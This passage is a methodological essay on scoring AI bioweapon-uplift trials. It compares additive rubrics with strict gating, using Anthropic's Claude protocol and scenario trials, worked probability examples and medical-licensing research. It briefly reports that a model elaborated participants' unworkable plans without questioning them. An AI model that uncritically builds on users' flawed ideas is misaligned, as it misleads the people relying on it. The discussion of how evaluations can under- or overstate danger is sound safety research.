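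The internet-only group in the Mythos Preview trial had six people. Anthropic plots this group's critical failures on a chart but doesn't give the average in the text. It reports that participants with the model wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group, but claims only that their protocols were better on average than those written with Opus 4.6. The figure of 6.6 for Opus 4.6 matches the one published two months earlier, which suggests that Anthropic reused the earlier group's protocols. If so, participants were not randomly assigned between the two models, and the gap of 2.3 failures could partly reflect differences between the people in each group.

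The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, the same as the best one written with Opus 4.6. No participant produced a complete protocol, and all but two had at least four failures. Under strict gating, every protocol would have failed, and Mythos Preview would have looked no better than Opus 4.6. Anthropic's threshold is a mean of fewer than 1.8 critical failures, so a single failure doesn't reduce a protocol's score to zero. Participants could meet that threshold without producing a working protocol, for example if each made exactly one critical error.

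The mark also leaves out the control arm. It is based only on how well people do with the model, so biologists who averaged 1.5 failures with only the internet could meet it while using a model that didn't help them at all. The threshold Anthropic dropped, a doubling of the score, compared the two arms and so measured uplift in the strict sense. The limit on failures instead measures what trained people and the model can do together, which a developer might well care about more.

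To test whether people were using the model less effectively than they could, Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols without a human participant, with access to extra software tools. These protocols had between three and five critical failures each and averaged 4.0, slightly fewer than those written by biologists using the model. They ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the human group. A typical biologist therefore seems to have added little to what the model could write alone, though the best biologist's protocol had one fewer critical failure than the best of the model's five.

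### Trials that look for one credible plan

Two other trials came closer to strict gating. In the first, which Anthropic describes in the Opus 4.6 card, 20 molecular biologists with doctorates had up to 20 hours over three days to write detailed reports on new biological workflows. One group could use the model and the other had only the internet. Several experts graded each report independently. Anthropic decided in advance that it would need to see both a significant difference between the groups and at least some participants who fully succeeded.

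Participants with the model scored about twice as high as the control group, and more of them wrote high-scoring reports. But the threshold required that someone succeed, and the graders didn't broadly agree that any one report was highly creative or likely to succeed, so the result fell short. Under the additive threshold from the Opus 4.5 protocol trial, a score more than twice the control group's, the same result would have been borderline.

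For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked ten biologists with doctorates, none of them experts in biological weapons or defence, to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological scenario. They all had access to the model and up to 16 hours to work. Outside experts then judged how much the model had helped and whether the plan could work. Even a single plan would have counted as a notable result if the graders found that the model had substantially improved it and that it was credibly executable, and if the results stood out from those of earlier models.

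No plan met both conditions. Experts found technical gaps in even the best ones on close inspection, and the graders considered the results similar to those for earlier models. The trial had no control group, so the graders could only judge from the text how much the model had helped. A threshold that a single plan can meet is also more likely to be met as the number of participants grows, so ten people all failing is weaker evidence than a hundred all failing.

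The graders noticed that the model contributed to these failures by developing some participants' unworkable initial ideas in detail without questioning them. An additive rubric could give such a plan a lot of credit because each later step may be sensible in itself, whereas a gate on the initial idea would fail it.

Experts who tested the model directly, outside the trial, similarly found that it tended to suggest complicated approaches over simple ones and presented speculative predictions as confidently as established steps. One said it had suggested technical solutions that "would actually guarantee failure". Several thought the model helped most where the user knew least, but another warned that this impression might arise partly because people don't recognise errors outside their own field. Novices can't fix fatal errors they don't recognise, which may be why detailed and fluent plans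 still contained several.

### What the results decided

Anthropic relied on the gates when it concluded that Opus 4.5 had not reached its next capability threshold, for help to state weapons programmes. In the protocol trial, the model had raised scores and reduced critical errors, but the remaining errors still made the protocols non-viable. The company admitted that the conclusion was less clear than it would have liked, partly because it had a limited understanding of what such programmes need. Anthropic reached the same conclusion for Opus 4.6 and warned that the margin was narrowing.

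By April 2026, Anthropic had rewritten its safety policy and replaced the old thresholds with two new ones. The lower threshold concerns help for people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. The higher one concerns help for more capable groups that want to make novel weapons, with consequences far worse than those of COVID-19. The protocol trial had been evidence about state programmes in the cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but in the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists it as evidence about known weapons, since the virus and the procedure are already in the published literature. The scenario trial provides evidence about novel weapons.

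This makes the result harder to interpret. The lower threshold concerns people with an undergraduate degree or similar, but the participants were biologists with doctorates. If trained biologists still make four fatal errors with the model's help, people with less training would presumably make more. But the study deliberately used a difficult virus, and a novice might choose an easier project.

In other tests, however, Mythos Preview working alone scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long automated virology tasks, both above the mark of 0.80. Anthropic decided it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the lower threshold and applied strong safeguards anyway, including classifiers that block dangerous requests in real time. Here too, the company did not relax its protections even though every protocol in one group contained fatal errors.

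Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 treated the lower threshold as reached but not the higher one. Anthropic still believed that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A count of errors in a protocol for a known virus is weak evidence about the higher threshold, because a group could follow published methods perfectly and still be unable to design something new.

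Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on a later version, Claude Mythos 5.1, agreed that it probably hadn't reached the higher threshold. They objected mainly that the decision depended on slow, subjective assessments by a small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three assessing the model's help with chemical weapons. They also criticised Anthropic for not having outsiders check its conclusions about chemical and biological risk, although it had done so for other risks. Publishing the data could be dangerous, but the reviewers suggested that an independent assessor could examine it privately and publish a conclusion. An assessor could check in the same way how graders had applied a list of gates that the company can't safely make public.

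## Why scores can rise while no plan would work

In Anthropic's planning trials, people with a model averaged as much as 63%, against about 25% for people without one, yet every plan contained a fatal error. This can happen even when the grading is correct, because an average score depends only on how often people get each step right. The share of plans that would work also depends on whether the mistakes fall in the same plans or different ones.

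### Ten steps that all have to be right

The radio example shows this most simply if all ten steps are gates. In the earlier versions, the box, the volume knob and the earth wire were optional. Suppose the listener now needs the box to keep out rain, the volume knob to play quietly at night and the earth wire to pick up a weak, distant station. All ten steps are then required, and each is still worth ten points.

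Suppose also that every writer in an arm has the same chance, p, of getting each step right, and that the steps are independent, so getting one right doesn't change the chance of getting another right. If p is 0.7, about 70 out of 100 writers get the first step right, 49 get the first two right, and 34 get the first three right. About three get all ten right. For any p, the mean score is 100 × p, but the working-plan share is p¹⁰.

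| Chance of getting each step right | Mean score | Working-plan share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 40 | 0.01% |
| 0.70 | 70 | 2.8% |
| 0.90 | 90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 90% |

If a model moved a study arm from the first row to the second, the average writer would have learned three more of the ten steps. In an arm of 25 people, the expected number of working plans would still be less than one.

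Steps usually differ in difficulty. Write pᵢ for the share of plans in an arm that get step i right. If the steps are independent, then

working-plan share = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

For a given mean score, this product is largest when all the steps are equally hard. If half the steps have a pass rate of 100% and the other half 40%, the mean score is 70, as in the second row of the table, but only 1% of plans work instead of 2.8%. If everyone gets nine steps right and nobody gets the tenth, the mean score is 90 and no plan works, although the table gives 35% for the same mean.

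### How the worse arm can have the better score

Call that group arm A, and suppose the step everyone misses is the loudspeaker connection. In arm B, half the writers get all ten steps right and the other half get only four.

| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps right in each plan | nine in every plan | ten in half the plans, four in the rest |
| Mean score | 90 | 70 |
| Working-plan share | 0% | 50% |

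If arm A had used an AI model and arm B only the internet, an additive rubric would show an uplift of 20 points. Under strict gating, the model would have reduced the share of working plans from half to zero. The two methods would still disagree if the study recruited more people, because the disagreement isn't due to chance. A cut-off of 80 points on the additive score would widen the disagreement, since every plan in arm A would count as a success but only half of those in arm B would.

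Real arms are never this tidy, but a group could come to resemble arm A if a model gave everyone sound advice on nine steps and the same bad advice on the tenth. A mixed group of hobbyists and beginners might look more like arm B. The reversal can also occur when results are less uniform. Suppose people in arm A get each of nine steps right 95% of the time and the loudspeaker connection right 5% of the time. In arm B, half the people get each step right 95% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. If each person's steps are independent, arm A averages 86 points with about 3% of its plans working, while arm B averages 67.5 points with about 30% working.

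### What the pass rates leave open

Without the assumption of independence, pass rates for the separate steps fix the mean score exactly but only limit the working-plan share.

If the battery and the loudspeaker connection are each right in 70% of plans, between 40% and 70% of plans have both right. The share is 70% if the same plans get both steps right. It is 40% if no plan fails both steps, because 30% of plans then fail on the battery and a different 30% fail on the connection. If the two steps are independent, the share is 49%.

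The same reasoning works for any number of steps. Adding a step can't increase the share of plans that are still perfect, and it can reduce that share by at most the fraction of plans that fail the new step. For n steps, therefore,

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ working-plan share ≤ the smallest pᵢ

The lower limit goes back to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet in 1935. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) presents it as a true minimum, meaning that some arrangement of successes and failures reaches it. *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) proves both limits for a wider class of events, adding one event at a time in much the same way.

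If each of ten steps is correct in 70% of plans, the sum is 7 and n − 1 is 9, so the lower limit on the share of plans that work is zero. The upper limit is 70%, and the mean score is 70 at both limits. No plan produces a working radio if every plan contains exactly three mistakes, spread evenly over the ten steps. If 70% of writers get every step right and the rest get every step wrong, 70% of the plans work. When each step is correct in 95% of plans, the range narrows to between 50% and 95%.

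A mean score can therefore prove that some plans work, but only if it is very high. With ten equally weighted gates, it must exceed 90% of the maximum, because at or below that level every plan could be missing at least one step. With 18 gates, it must exceed 94.4%.

The upper limit can be informative at much lower scores. In the invented radio trial used to show how additive uplift breaks down by item, the model arm averaged 63 points and the control arm 51. Only 20% of plans in each arm connected the loudspeaker, so no more than 20% of either arm's plans could work, however much the model improved the aerials and boxes. If the steps were independent, about 0.08% of plans in the control arm and 0.4% in the model arm would work. The 12-point gain would then correspond to a fivefold increase in the share of working plans, though almost all plans in both arms would still fail.

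### When mistakes come together

The correlation between steps determines where the share of working plans falls between its limits. If people who get one step right also tend to get the others right, mistakes are concentrated in the weaker plans and more plans have no mistakes, but the mean score doesn't change.

Differences in skill are one source of such correlation. Suppose half the writers in an arm get each step right with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.45. The pass rate for every step is 70% and the mean score is 70, just as in an arm where everyone has a probability of 0.7. But about 30% of the plans work instead of 2.8%, and nearly all of them come from the stronger half. A study that recruits a more varied group could therefore find about ten times as many working plans even if its mean score stays the same.

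Correlation between steps can also be negative. Participants have limited time, so someone who spends the whole afternoon on the tuning circuit may neglect the amplifier. If success on one step tends to make failure on another more likely, the number of mistakes varies less from plan to plan, and fewer plans have no mistakes.

To know the share of working plans, someone has to count the plans that pass every gate, because checking the steps two at a time is not enough. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* covers the case where every pair of events is independent but larger groups need not be. Pairwise independence raises the lower limit on the share in some cases, but for ten equally hard steps the limit is still zero unless the pass rate exceeds eight ninths, or about 89%. With ten steps at 70%, the share could be anything from 0 to 17.5%. An arm reaches the top of that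 range if 17.5% of its plans have all ten steps right, 30% have seven and 52.5% have six, with the missing steps chosen at random. A researcher who examined only pairs would find no correlation in that arm, although it has six times as many working plans as it would under full independence.

An experiment with AI models shows how independence can fail. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to words. At every turn the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The researchers supplied the plan and all the knowledge, so a model could fail only in carrying out the plan. Their two accuracy measures closely resemble the two kinds of rubric. Step accuracy counts an update as correct even if the total was already wrong, while task accuracy requires that the model has made no mistakes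 so far.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first. This was partly because accuracy on individual steps fell as the task went on. The more errors the researchers planted in the record of earlier turns, the more mistakes the models made later. Planted errors did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering.

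When errors lead to further errors, they lower the average accuracy but also cluster, so more runs are free of mistakes than the product formula predicts from that average. Sinha and colleagues tested AI models on arithmetic, which is weak evidence about how a biologist's mistakes cluster in a written protocol. One wrong assumption early in a protocol could plausibly cause several later errors, but researchers would have to check the plans from their own study to find out.

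### A mean count of fatal errors is also a sum

The critical-failure count has the same limitation, because it is an additive score too. Averaged over an arm, it is the sum of the failure rates of the gates. If F̄ is the mean count and K is the number of gates, then

max(0, 1 − F̄) ≤ working-plan share ≤ 1 − F̄/K

Only a mean below one guarantees that some plans work.

The table below applies this to 18 gates, the number in Anthropic's virology protocol trial, but its figures are illustrative and are not the trial's findings. The second column assumes that failures are independent and every gate is equally hard. The third column makes neither assumption.

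| Mean critical failures out of 18 | Working-plan share if failures are independent and equally likely | Possible range without those assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 | 0.001% | 0 to 53% |
| 6.6 | 0.03% | 0 to 63% |
| 4.3 | 0.7% | 0 to 76% |
| 1.8 | 15% | 0 to 90% |
| 1.0 | 36% | 0 to 94% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 50% to 97% |

Anthropic reported the first three means, in its card for Mythos Preview and earlier, for people using Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The mean count fell by about half from the first model to the last. Over the same range, the working-plan share in the second column rises about 600-fold but stays below 1%. At the Mythos Preview share, twelve participants would be expected to produce about 0.09 working protocols. The simple model therefore predicts that the Mythos Preview group would produce none, as was observed, and it would have predicted the same for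 the two earlier models.

The actual protocols seem to have been more alike than in the simple model. If failures were independent and equally likely, with a mean of 4.3 per protocol, about 35% of protocols, or four of the twelve, would have three failures or fewer. Only two did. Perhaps nearly everyone failed the same few hard gates, although twelve protocols are too few to rule out chance. If some gates are much harder than others, the 0.7% estimate is too high, because the product of the pass rates is largest when the gates are equally hard. If nobody could pass one particular gate, even a trial with thousands of participants would produce no working protocol.

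The same arithmetic helps interpret Anthropic's change of threshold from a mean of 4.5 failures to 1.8. If the gates are independent and equally difficult, about 0.6% of plans would work at a mean of 4.5 failures, compared with 15% at a mean of 1.8. The share of working plans at the new threshold is therefore about 27 times as large, although the permitted number of failures fell by only 60%. The 15% figure depends entirely on the two assumptions.

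The mean number of failed gates can also rank two arms in the wrong order. Suppose every plan in one arm fails one gate, so the mean is 1 and no plan works. In another arm, three quarters of the plans fail no gates and the rest fail eight each, so the mean is 2 and 75% of the plans work. With a threshold of 1.8, only the first arm would count as a notable result.

### The O-ring model

Economists have studied this problem in the production of goods. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models processes in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can greatly reduce the value of the product. The theory is named after the O-rings on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather at launch made the O-rings malfunction.

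A firm's product requires n tasks, each done by one worker. A worker's skill q is the share of the product's maximum value that is left, on average, after the worker has done the task. Expected output is

E(y) = kᵅ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here k is the firm's capital, α describes how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. The product in brackets has the same form as the radio formula. A firm can't replace one skilled worker with several mediocre ones.

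The model is broader than strict gating because it allows for partial loss of value. A q of 0.95 could describe a worker who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the product, or one who always leaves the product with 95% of its value. Kremer gives the example of slightly imperfect garments, which sell at half price. A gate doesn't allow partial value, so it corresponds only to the worker who either succeeds completely or ruins the product. Kremer uses that stricter assumption in a version of the model where workers do the tasks in sequence and a mistake at any stage destroys the product.

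Kremer also assumes that different workers make mistakes independently. This is more plausible for a factory, where a different person does each task, than for an uplift study in which one participant writes the whole plan, because that participant's skill, effort and misunderstandings affect every step.

In the model, improving one worker adds more to output when the other workers are good. In a firm full of careless workers, one careful worker makes little difference, because somebody else will probably spoil the product. Suppose an AI model raises the share of plans that connect the loudspeaker from 50% to 100%, and the steps are independent. Under additive scoring, the mean score rises by five points regardless of how well people do on the other nine steps. But the share of working plans rises from 2% to 4% if people get each of those nine steps right 70% of the time, and from about 32%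 to 63% if they get each right 95% of the time. An AI model that would help experienced people a great deal might therefore add hardly any working plans in a trial with novices.

The later paper *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* applies the idea to whole economies, where trouble at one point in a production chain can reduce output substantially if the inputs complement one another. It also treats final consumer goods as easy to substitute for one another, and there the most productive parts of the economy matter disproportionately. In an economy, as in a rubric, whether strength in one place can make up for weakness in another depends on what is being combined. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theory of automation that builds on Kremer's, adds that the gains from AI depend on how the tasks it can do are arranged in a workflow, as well as on how many there are. A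 whole chain of neighbouring steps may become automatable at once.

### Small gains near the top

The product formula also implies that an additive score can make an important improvement look minor. In the table for the ten-step radio, raising the mean score from 40 to 70 adds fewer than three working plans per hundred, while raising it from 90 to 95 adds 25. With 18 independent and equally hard gates, reducing the mean number of failures from 8.4 to 4.3 adds less than one working plan per hundred, while reducing it from 1.8 to 0.5 adds about 45.

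Sinha and colleagues make a similar argument about AI models. If a model has the same accuracy p at every step, never corrects itself and fails the task after a single error, the number of steps at which its success rate drops to s is approximately

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The chance of a perfect run falls below half at the 14th step if accuracy is 95% per step, and at the 69th if it is 99%. This improvement of four percentage points makes the feasible task about five times as long, even though the model would seem to have almost stopped improving on a test of single steps. The authors use these assumptions only to build intuition, since their experiments found that accuracy changes during a task.

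A developer that watches for a large increase in the mean score or a large ratio between the arms could miss such a change. An increase from 90 to 95 is a ratio of only 1.06, far below the doubling that Anthropic once set as one of its two thresholds for the protocol trial. The change in working plans is even larger if everyone is missing the same step. If arm A got a better model and half its writers then connected the loudspeaker, the mean score would also rise from 90 to 95, but the share of working plans would rise from zero to 50%.

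## What strict gating loses: rare successes, grading errors and repairable mistakes

An additive score can miss the last few improvements that make a nearly correct plan work, while strict gating can miss all the progress before them. Under strict gating, graders' mistakes also accumulate over a long list of gates, and a real builder might repair some of the errors that cause a written plan to fail. Readers may take "no working plans" to mean that the model didn't help. Much of the evidence on these objections comes from professional examinations, where researchers have argued about similar pass rules for decades.

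### When no plan passes

A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that nearly everyone gets the lowest result, so the test can't tell a weak group from a better one. In Anthropic's virology protocol trial, all 12 protocols written with Mythos Preview contained fatal errors. Let s be the true working-plan share, meaning the share the trial would find if it could recruit an unlimited number of similar people. The chance that 12 plans all fail is (1 − s)¹². The highest value of s that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

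(1 − s)¹² = 0.05, so s = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

Zero working plans out of 12 is therefore consistent with a true share of up to about 22%. The internet-only group in that trial had six people. If none of their protocols worked either, the same calculation would give a true share of up to 39%, so the two zeros would be very weak evidence about the difference between the groups.

The calculation also works in reverse, to show how many plans a trial needs before it is likely to find one that works. The chance of at least one success in N plans is 1 − (1 − s)^N. Setting this to 95% gives

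N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − s)

If fatal errors were independent and equally likely at every gate, the average of 4.3 failures with Mythos Preview would imply that about 0.735% of plans would succeed. At that rate, it would take roughly 410 plans to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

| True working-plan share | Chance that none of 12 plans works | Plans needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
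|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 92% | about 410 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
| 10% | 28% | 29 |
| 22% | 5% | 12 |

If a model raised the share from zero to 10%, a trial this size would have a 28% chance of showing no effect. Even a group a third the size of Amazon's 527-person trial would have a 27% chance of missing a share of 0.7%. A share that small could still matter, because if 1,000 people made the attempt, about seven would end up with a working plan.

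A small surgical assessment shows the same effect in people whose skill is not in doubt. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* tested 13 trainees at eight stations, each covering a different operation. All seven senior trainees and two of the six juniors passed on their total marks. Nine trainees also passed when the rule added a requirement to pass half the stations. Only one trainee passed all eight, so a rule requiring that would have failed at least six of the seven seniors and hidden most of the difference between the two groups.

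Gates lose this information only if the study reports nothing except the share of working plans. The same grading also produces a count of critical failures, which can show change among plans that still fail. That count fell by about half between Claude Opus 4 and Mythos Preview. It also helps to interpret the finding that none of the 12 plans worked. The 22% upper bound on the success rate ignores how the plans failed. All but two of them had at least four critical failures, so it is hard to believe that one in five similar biologists would have made none.

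### When graders make mistakes

Suppose a plan is sound, and a grader working through 18 gates wrongly fails each one 5% of the time. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that the plan survives is

0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.40

With 18 gates, graders who are right 95% of the time at each gate would reject 60% of sound plans. On an additive rubric with 18 equal items, the same error rate would lower a perfect plan's score from 100 to 95 on average. To pass 90% of sound plans, graders would have to wrongly fail them at each gate less than 0.6% of the time.

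Graders can also overlook a fatal error, and if it is the only one in the plan, the plan passes. This matters most when working plans are rare. Suppose graders overlook 10% of fatal errors and wrongly fail 5% of sound gates. Of 1,000 plans averaging 4.3 fatal errors each, about seven would be sound under the independence model, and graders would pass about three of those. They would also pass about two plans that can't work. The reported total of five is fairly close to the true seven, but two of those five plans would mislead anyone who examined them to learn what the AI had made possible.

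Examiners often disagree about critical errors. *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment* (Davis-Becker and Buckendahl, 2011) studied a year of clinical licensing examinations for dentists in a group of US states. Three examiners scored each procedure independently, and an error counted only if at least two saw it. Examiners noted 280 critical errors, any of which could fail the candidate, but a second examiner confirmed only 111 (40%). Agreement was lower for minor errors, at 23%.

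The figures don't show whether the lone examiners were right. If they were mistaken, a single grader would have failed many candidates unfairly, but if they were right, the two-examiner rule let serious errors through. *Evaluating the use of BodyWorks Eve® high-fidelity ultrasound simulation equipment* describes an assessment in which eight of 16 participants fell short in a critical area and would have failed automatically in a real examination. Three of them missed the required level on just one criterion, so a different judgement on that criterion could have changed their result.

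Testing specialists have long been uneasy about strict gating. In *Evaluating the Appropriateness and Use of Domain Critical Errors*, Buckendahl and Davis-Becker (2012) call it "perilous" to decide a candidate's result on a small number of items, because so little evidence supports the decision. They add that experts tend to feel strongly about their subject and may overemphasise very small parts of it.

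Using several graders can reduce the problem considerably. If three graders each wrongly fail a sound gate 5% of the time, and a failure counts only when at least two of them agree, the error rate per gate falls to about 0.7%. About 88% of sound plans then survive 18 gates. If each grader overlooks one fatal error in ten, the majority overlooks fewer than 3%. But these figures assume that graders make mistakes independently. When the wording of a gate is ambiguous, all three may misread it in the same way, and a majority vote won't correct the error.

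The other remedy is to use gates with clearer criteria. In *Gating items*, Judd (2009) collects examples from tests of pilots, plumbers, vets and computer administrators, and finds that their gates usually have very objective criteria, such as whether a pilot lands the plane within three tries or whether a plumber's pipes leak. Judd argues that it is fair to fail someone on a single such item because people will probably do at work what they do in the test. That argument is weaker for written plans, because the grader has to predict whether the plan would work and can't observe the result.

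Licensing bodies also have a reason to be strict that doesn't apply in a misuse study. According to Buckendahl and Davis-Becker, they would rather fail some qualified candidates than pass unqualified ones, because their job is to protect the public. In a misuse study, wrongly failing a sound plan makes the model look safer than it is, so copying the strictness of a dental examination would make the more dangerous kind of error more likely.

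### How pass rules change examination results

Onishi (2018) applied both kinds of pass rule to the same 251 doctors, who took Japan's national examination for family medicine specialists between 2015 and 2017. The exam had four components: clinical skills, communication, multiple-choice questions and a portfolio of reports. Between 4% and 8% of the doctors failed each component. If they had to pass all four, 18.7% (47 doctors) would have failed overall, compared with 4.8% (12 doctors) if a weighted total decided the result. These results are simulated from real scores because the organisers don't disclose details of their pass marks.

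The strict rule also gave less stable results. Its decision consistency, which measures how far pass/fail decisions would agree beyond chance, was 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement. The weighted total had a reliability of 0.86, but the two numbers are not directly comparable, because that statistic measures how consistently the scores separate stronger from weaker candidates. A fairer comparison is between two versions of the strict rule. When Onishi merged clinical skills and communication into one component, leaving three to pass, consistency rose to 0.50 and the same 18.7% failed.

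Reliable components don't guarantee a consistent overall decision. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, analysed an assessment of 147 medical students in Heidelberg, who had to pass two written papers and a practical examination separately. Each part had a reliability above 0.75, yet the consistency of the overall decision was only 0.47 on the same chance-corrected scale. One reason is that only seven students failed any part. When nearly everyone gets the same result, two tests will agree most of the time by chance, and the statistic counts only agreement beyond chance. An uplift study in which nearly every plan fails has the same problem, so its graders could agree on almost every plan and still be unreliable at identifying the rare one that works.

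Many practical examinations use a milder rule: candidates need a minimum total score and a minimum number of passed stations. Homer (2026), in *A review of the dynamic setting of the stations-to-pass requirement*, examined such a rule for 32,234 candidates in the UK's practical test for doctors who qualified abroad. Under the old fixed requirement, usually 10 of 16 stations, 59.0% would have passed, and 10.6% would have failed only because they passed too few stations. The current requirement varies with the difficulty of each exam. It is nine stations in about half of the 16-station exams and ten in nearly all the rest. Under this requirement, 63.7% passed and 5.9% failed on the station rule alone. Requiring one fewer station in about half the exams changed the result for about 1,500 people. A misuse study that requires participants to pass every gate could be at least as sensitive to the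 inclusion of one doubtful gate.

These findings favour adding up scores only when the aim is to estimate ability from a sample of tasks, as in an examination. Someone who does well at 15 stations and badly at the sixteenth is probably a competent doctor who had a brief lapse, so it makes sense to let the other stations outweigh that one. In a plan, good steps can't make up for a fatal error. A total score may be more stable from one grading to the next, but it doesn't measure whether the plan would work.

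There is also some evidence that experts think in terms of critical items. Tappan, Freeland and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards*, studied a test in which physical therapy students help a patient move in bed. Nine judges unanimously picked 14 of the 48 checklist items as essential for safety. Other teachers had scored students on the checklist and also said whether each one should pass overall. Each extra point on the safety score multiplied the odds of a pass by about 19, while the total score had no statistically significant effect once safety was taken into account. The estimate is very imprecise (confidence interval 2.3 to 157), and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how much their pass marks varied. Still, it suggests that a total score can obscure what experts care about most.

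The dental examinations provide similar but ambiguous evidence. Excluding root canals, where every error counted as critical, candidates failed 31 procedures. They would have passed 22 of those on points, but failed because of a critical error. Either the gates caught dangerous work that the points missed, or examiners failed some of those candidates by mistake. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl found a moderate correlation between critical and minor errors overall (0.38), but almost none for one type of filling (0.06), and recommended further investigation.

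### Mistakes that a real builder could fix

Someone carrying out a written plan can react when something goes wrong. A person who builds the silent radio will notice at once that it makes no sound. They can describe the problem to the model, learn that the loudspeaker needs connecting and fix it in a minute. Strict gating of the written plan would have recorded a failure, although the builder ended up with a working radio.

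Retries can make an enormous difference. If a plan has ten steps and the writer has a 70% chance of getting each one right, about 2.8% of plans work as written. Now suppose the builder can tell whether each step has worked and may try it up to three times, with the same 70% chance each time. The chance of completing a step rises to 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, and the chance of completing all ten is

0.973¹⁰ ≈ 0.76

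On these assumptions, a study that counted only plans that work as written would report a 2.8% success rate, even though three quarters of the builders would succeed. Ho and Berg (2025) suggest in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that uplift studies may also understate the danger because real attempts could last much longer than a study, and the people making them might be more motivated than paid participants.

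But retries work only if the builder notices the failure, has the resources for another attempt and has something left to repair. If one of the ten steps allows only a single try, the chance of finishing drops from 76% to 55%, and with two such steps it drops to 39%. Retries also don't help if the builder misunderstands a step and makes the same mistake every time.

A radio can go wrong in all these ways. Connecting the battery backwards may destroy the amplifier, so the builder has to buy another. A badly wound coil is harder to diagnose, because a radio that only hisses might instead have a poor aerial or no station in range. A beginner could replace the aerial several times before suspecting the coil. Asking the model may not help if its answers build on a mistaken idea instead of challenging it, as Mythos Preview's sometimes did.

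Judd describes a test for database administrators in which the examiners deliberately crash the system. Candidates can restore the data if they have backed it up, but otherwise the loss is permanent. The dental examinations similarly distinguish minor errors from critical ones. If a candidate removes the decay but leaves the tooth slightly the wrong shape for a filling, the error is minor because the next stage will probably correct it. Drilling so deep that the tooth can no longer take a filling is a critical error, because the patient now needs a crown. If a gate covers only critical errors like these, candidates don't fail for mistakes that would ordinarily be repaired.

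Some examinations allow retries. Pilots, for example, get three attempts at landing. *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* describes a contraceptive training programme in Nigeria in which trainees had to get every critical step right and at least 80% of the others. Those who failed got further instruction and another attempt. But retries also let some candidates pass by luck. The Heidelberg students could repeat each component twice, and Möltner and colleagues estimated that about half of those below the required standard would eventually pass, even if they learned nothing between attempts. This is a flaw in a medical exam, which is meant to establish competence, but luck is part of the risk in a misuse assessment, where success on the third try still counts.

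How much gates understate danger thus depends on which errors remain. In a real biological project, materials can be hard to replace, and Ho and Berg cite virologists who point out that suitable laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. That gives some reason to treat errors in such a project as harder to repair than a loose wire. But without Anthropic's list of gates, outsiders can't tell how many of the failures in a typical Mythos Preview protocol a determined person would have noticed and fixed.

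### When "no working plans" sounds like "no uplift"

When neither arm produces a working plan, researchers can easily report "no uplift", even if the model left people one simple repair away from success. Anthropic avoided that conclusion when it chose stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 despite the lack of a working plan.

Ho and Berg took a similar view when they reviewed the biological risk evaluations of eight AI developers in June 2025. They concluded that the evaluations didn't provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. But they attributed this mainly to how little the evaluations could reveal, and they considered Anthropic's precautions for Opus 4 largely justified.

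Relying on points carries the opposite risk. Scores may rise without bringing anyone closer to a working plan, and an alarmed developer may then impose restrictions that mostly affect legitimate users. Judd describes how the US Navy once chose sonar trainees by their combined score on several tests. Many then failed the training because they couldn't judge tones well, a weakness that their high marks for mechanical comprehension had hidden in the totals. The Navy eventually set separate minimum scores.

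In medical examinations, additive scoring can give false reassurance. Homer and Russell (2021), in *Conjunctive standards in OSCEs*, explain that without a minimum number of stations to pass, a candidate could in theory pass the examination after failing most of them. They report that many examination designers add this requirement as a safety net, but warn that making any single station compulsory is hard to defend because one decision is so unreliable. In a misuse study, equally lenient scoring would produce a false alarm, because a high score there indicates greater risk.

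Low scores are therefore most convincing under additive scoring, and high scores under strict gating. Ho and Berg say that a poor result on standard biology benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a good result is highly ambiguous. Much the same is true of an additive rubric for plans. With strict gating, a plan that passes every gate is a serious warning if the graders are right, but a zero is ambiguous. Twelve plans with four fatal errors each, some of them beyond repair, are somewhat reassuring. Twelve plans that each lack one obvious wire would also score zero, but they should worry a developer much more.

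## Rubrics that combine points, gates and whole-plan judgements

Additive scoring can give a high score to a plan that would fail, and strict gating gives a plan missing one essential part the same result as a blank page. Hybrid rubrics try to avoid both problems. Anthropic's protocol rubric, which has 96 points and 18 gates, does this by keeping two separate numbers. Other rubrics produce a single number, so their designers have to decide how much a fatal error should lower it.

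The answers differ widely for the silent radio. The plan gets nine of its ten steps right but omits the loudspeaker connection, which we can take to be the eighth step.

| Rule | How it works | Result for the silent radio |
|---|---|---|
| Additive score | Ten points for each correct step | 90 out of 100 |
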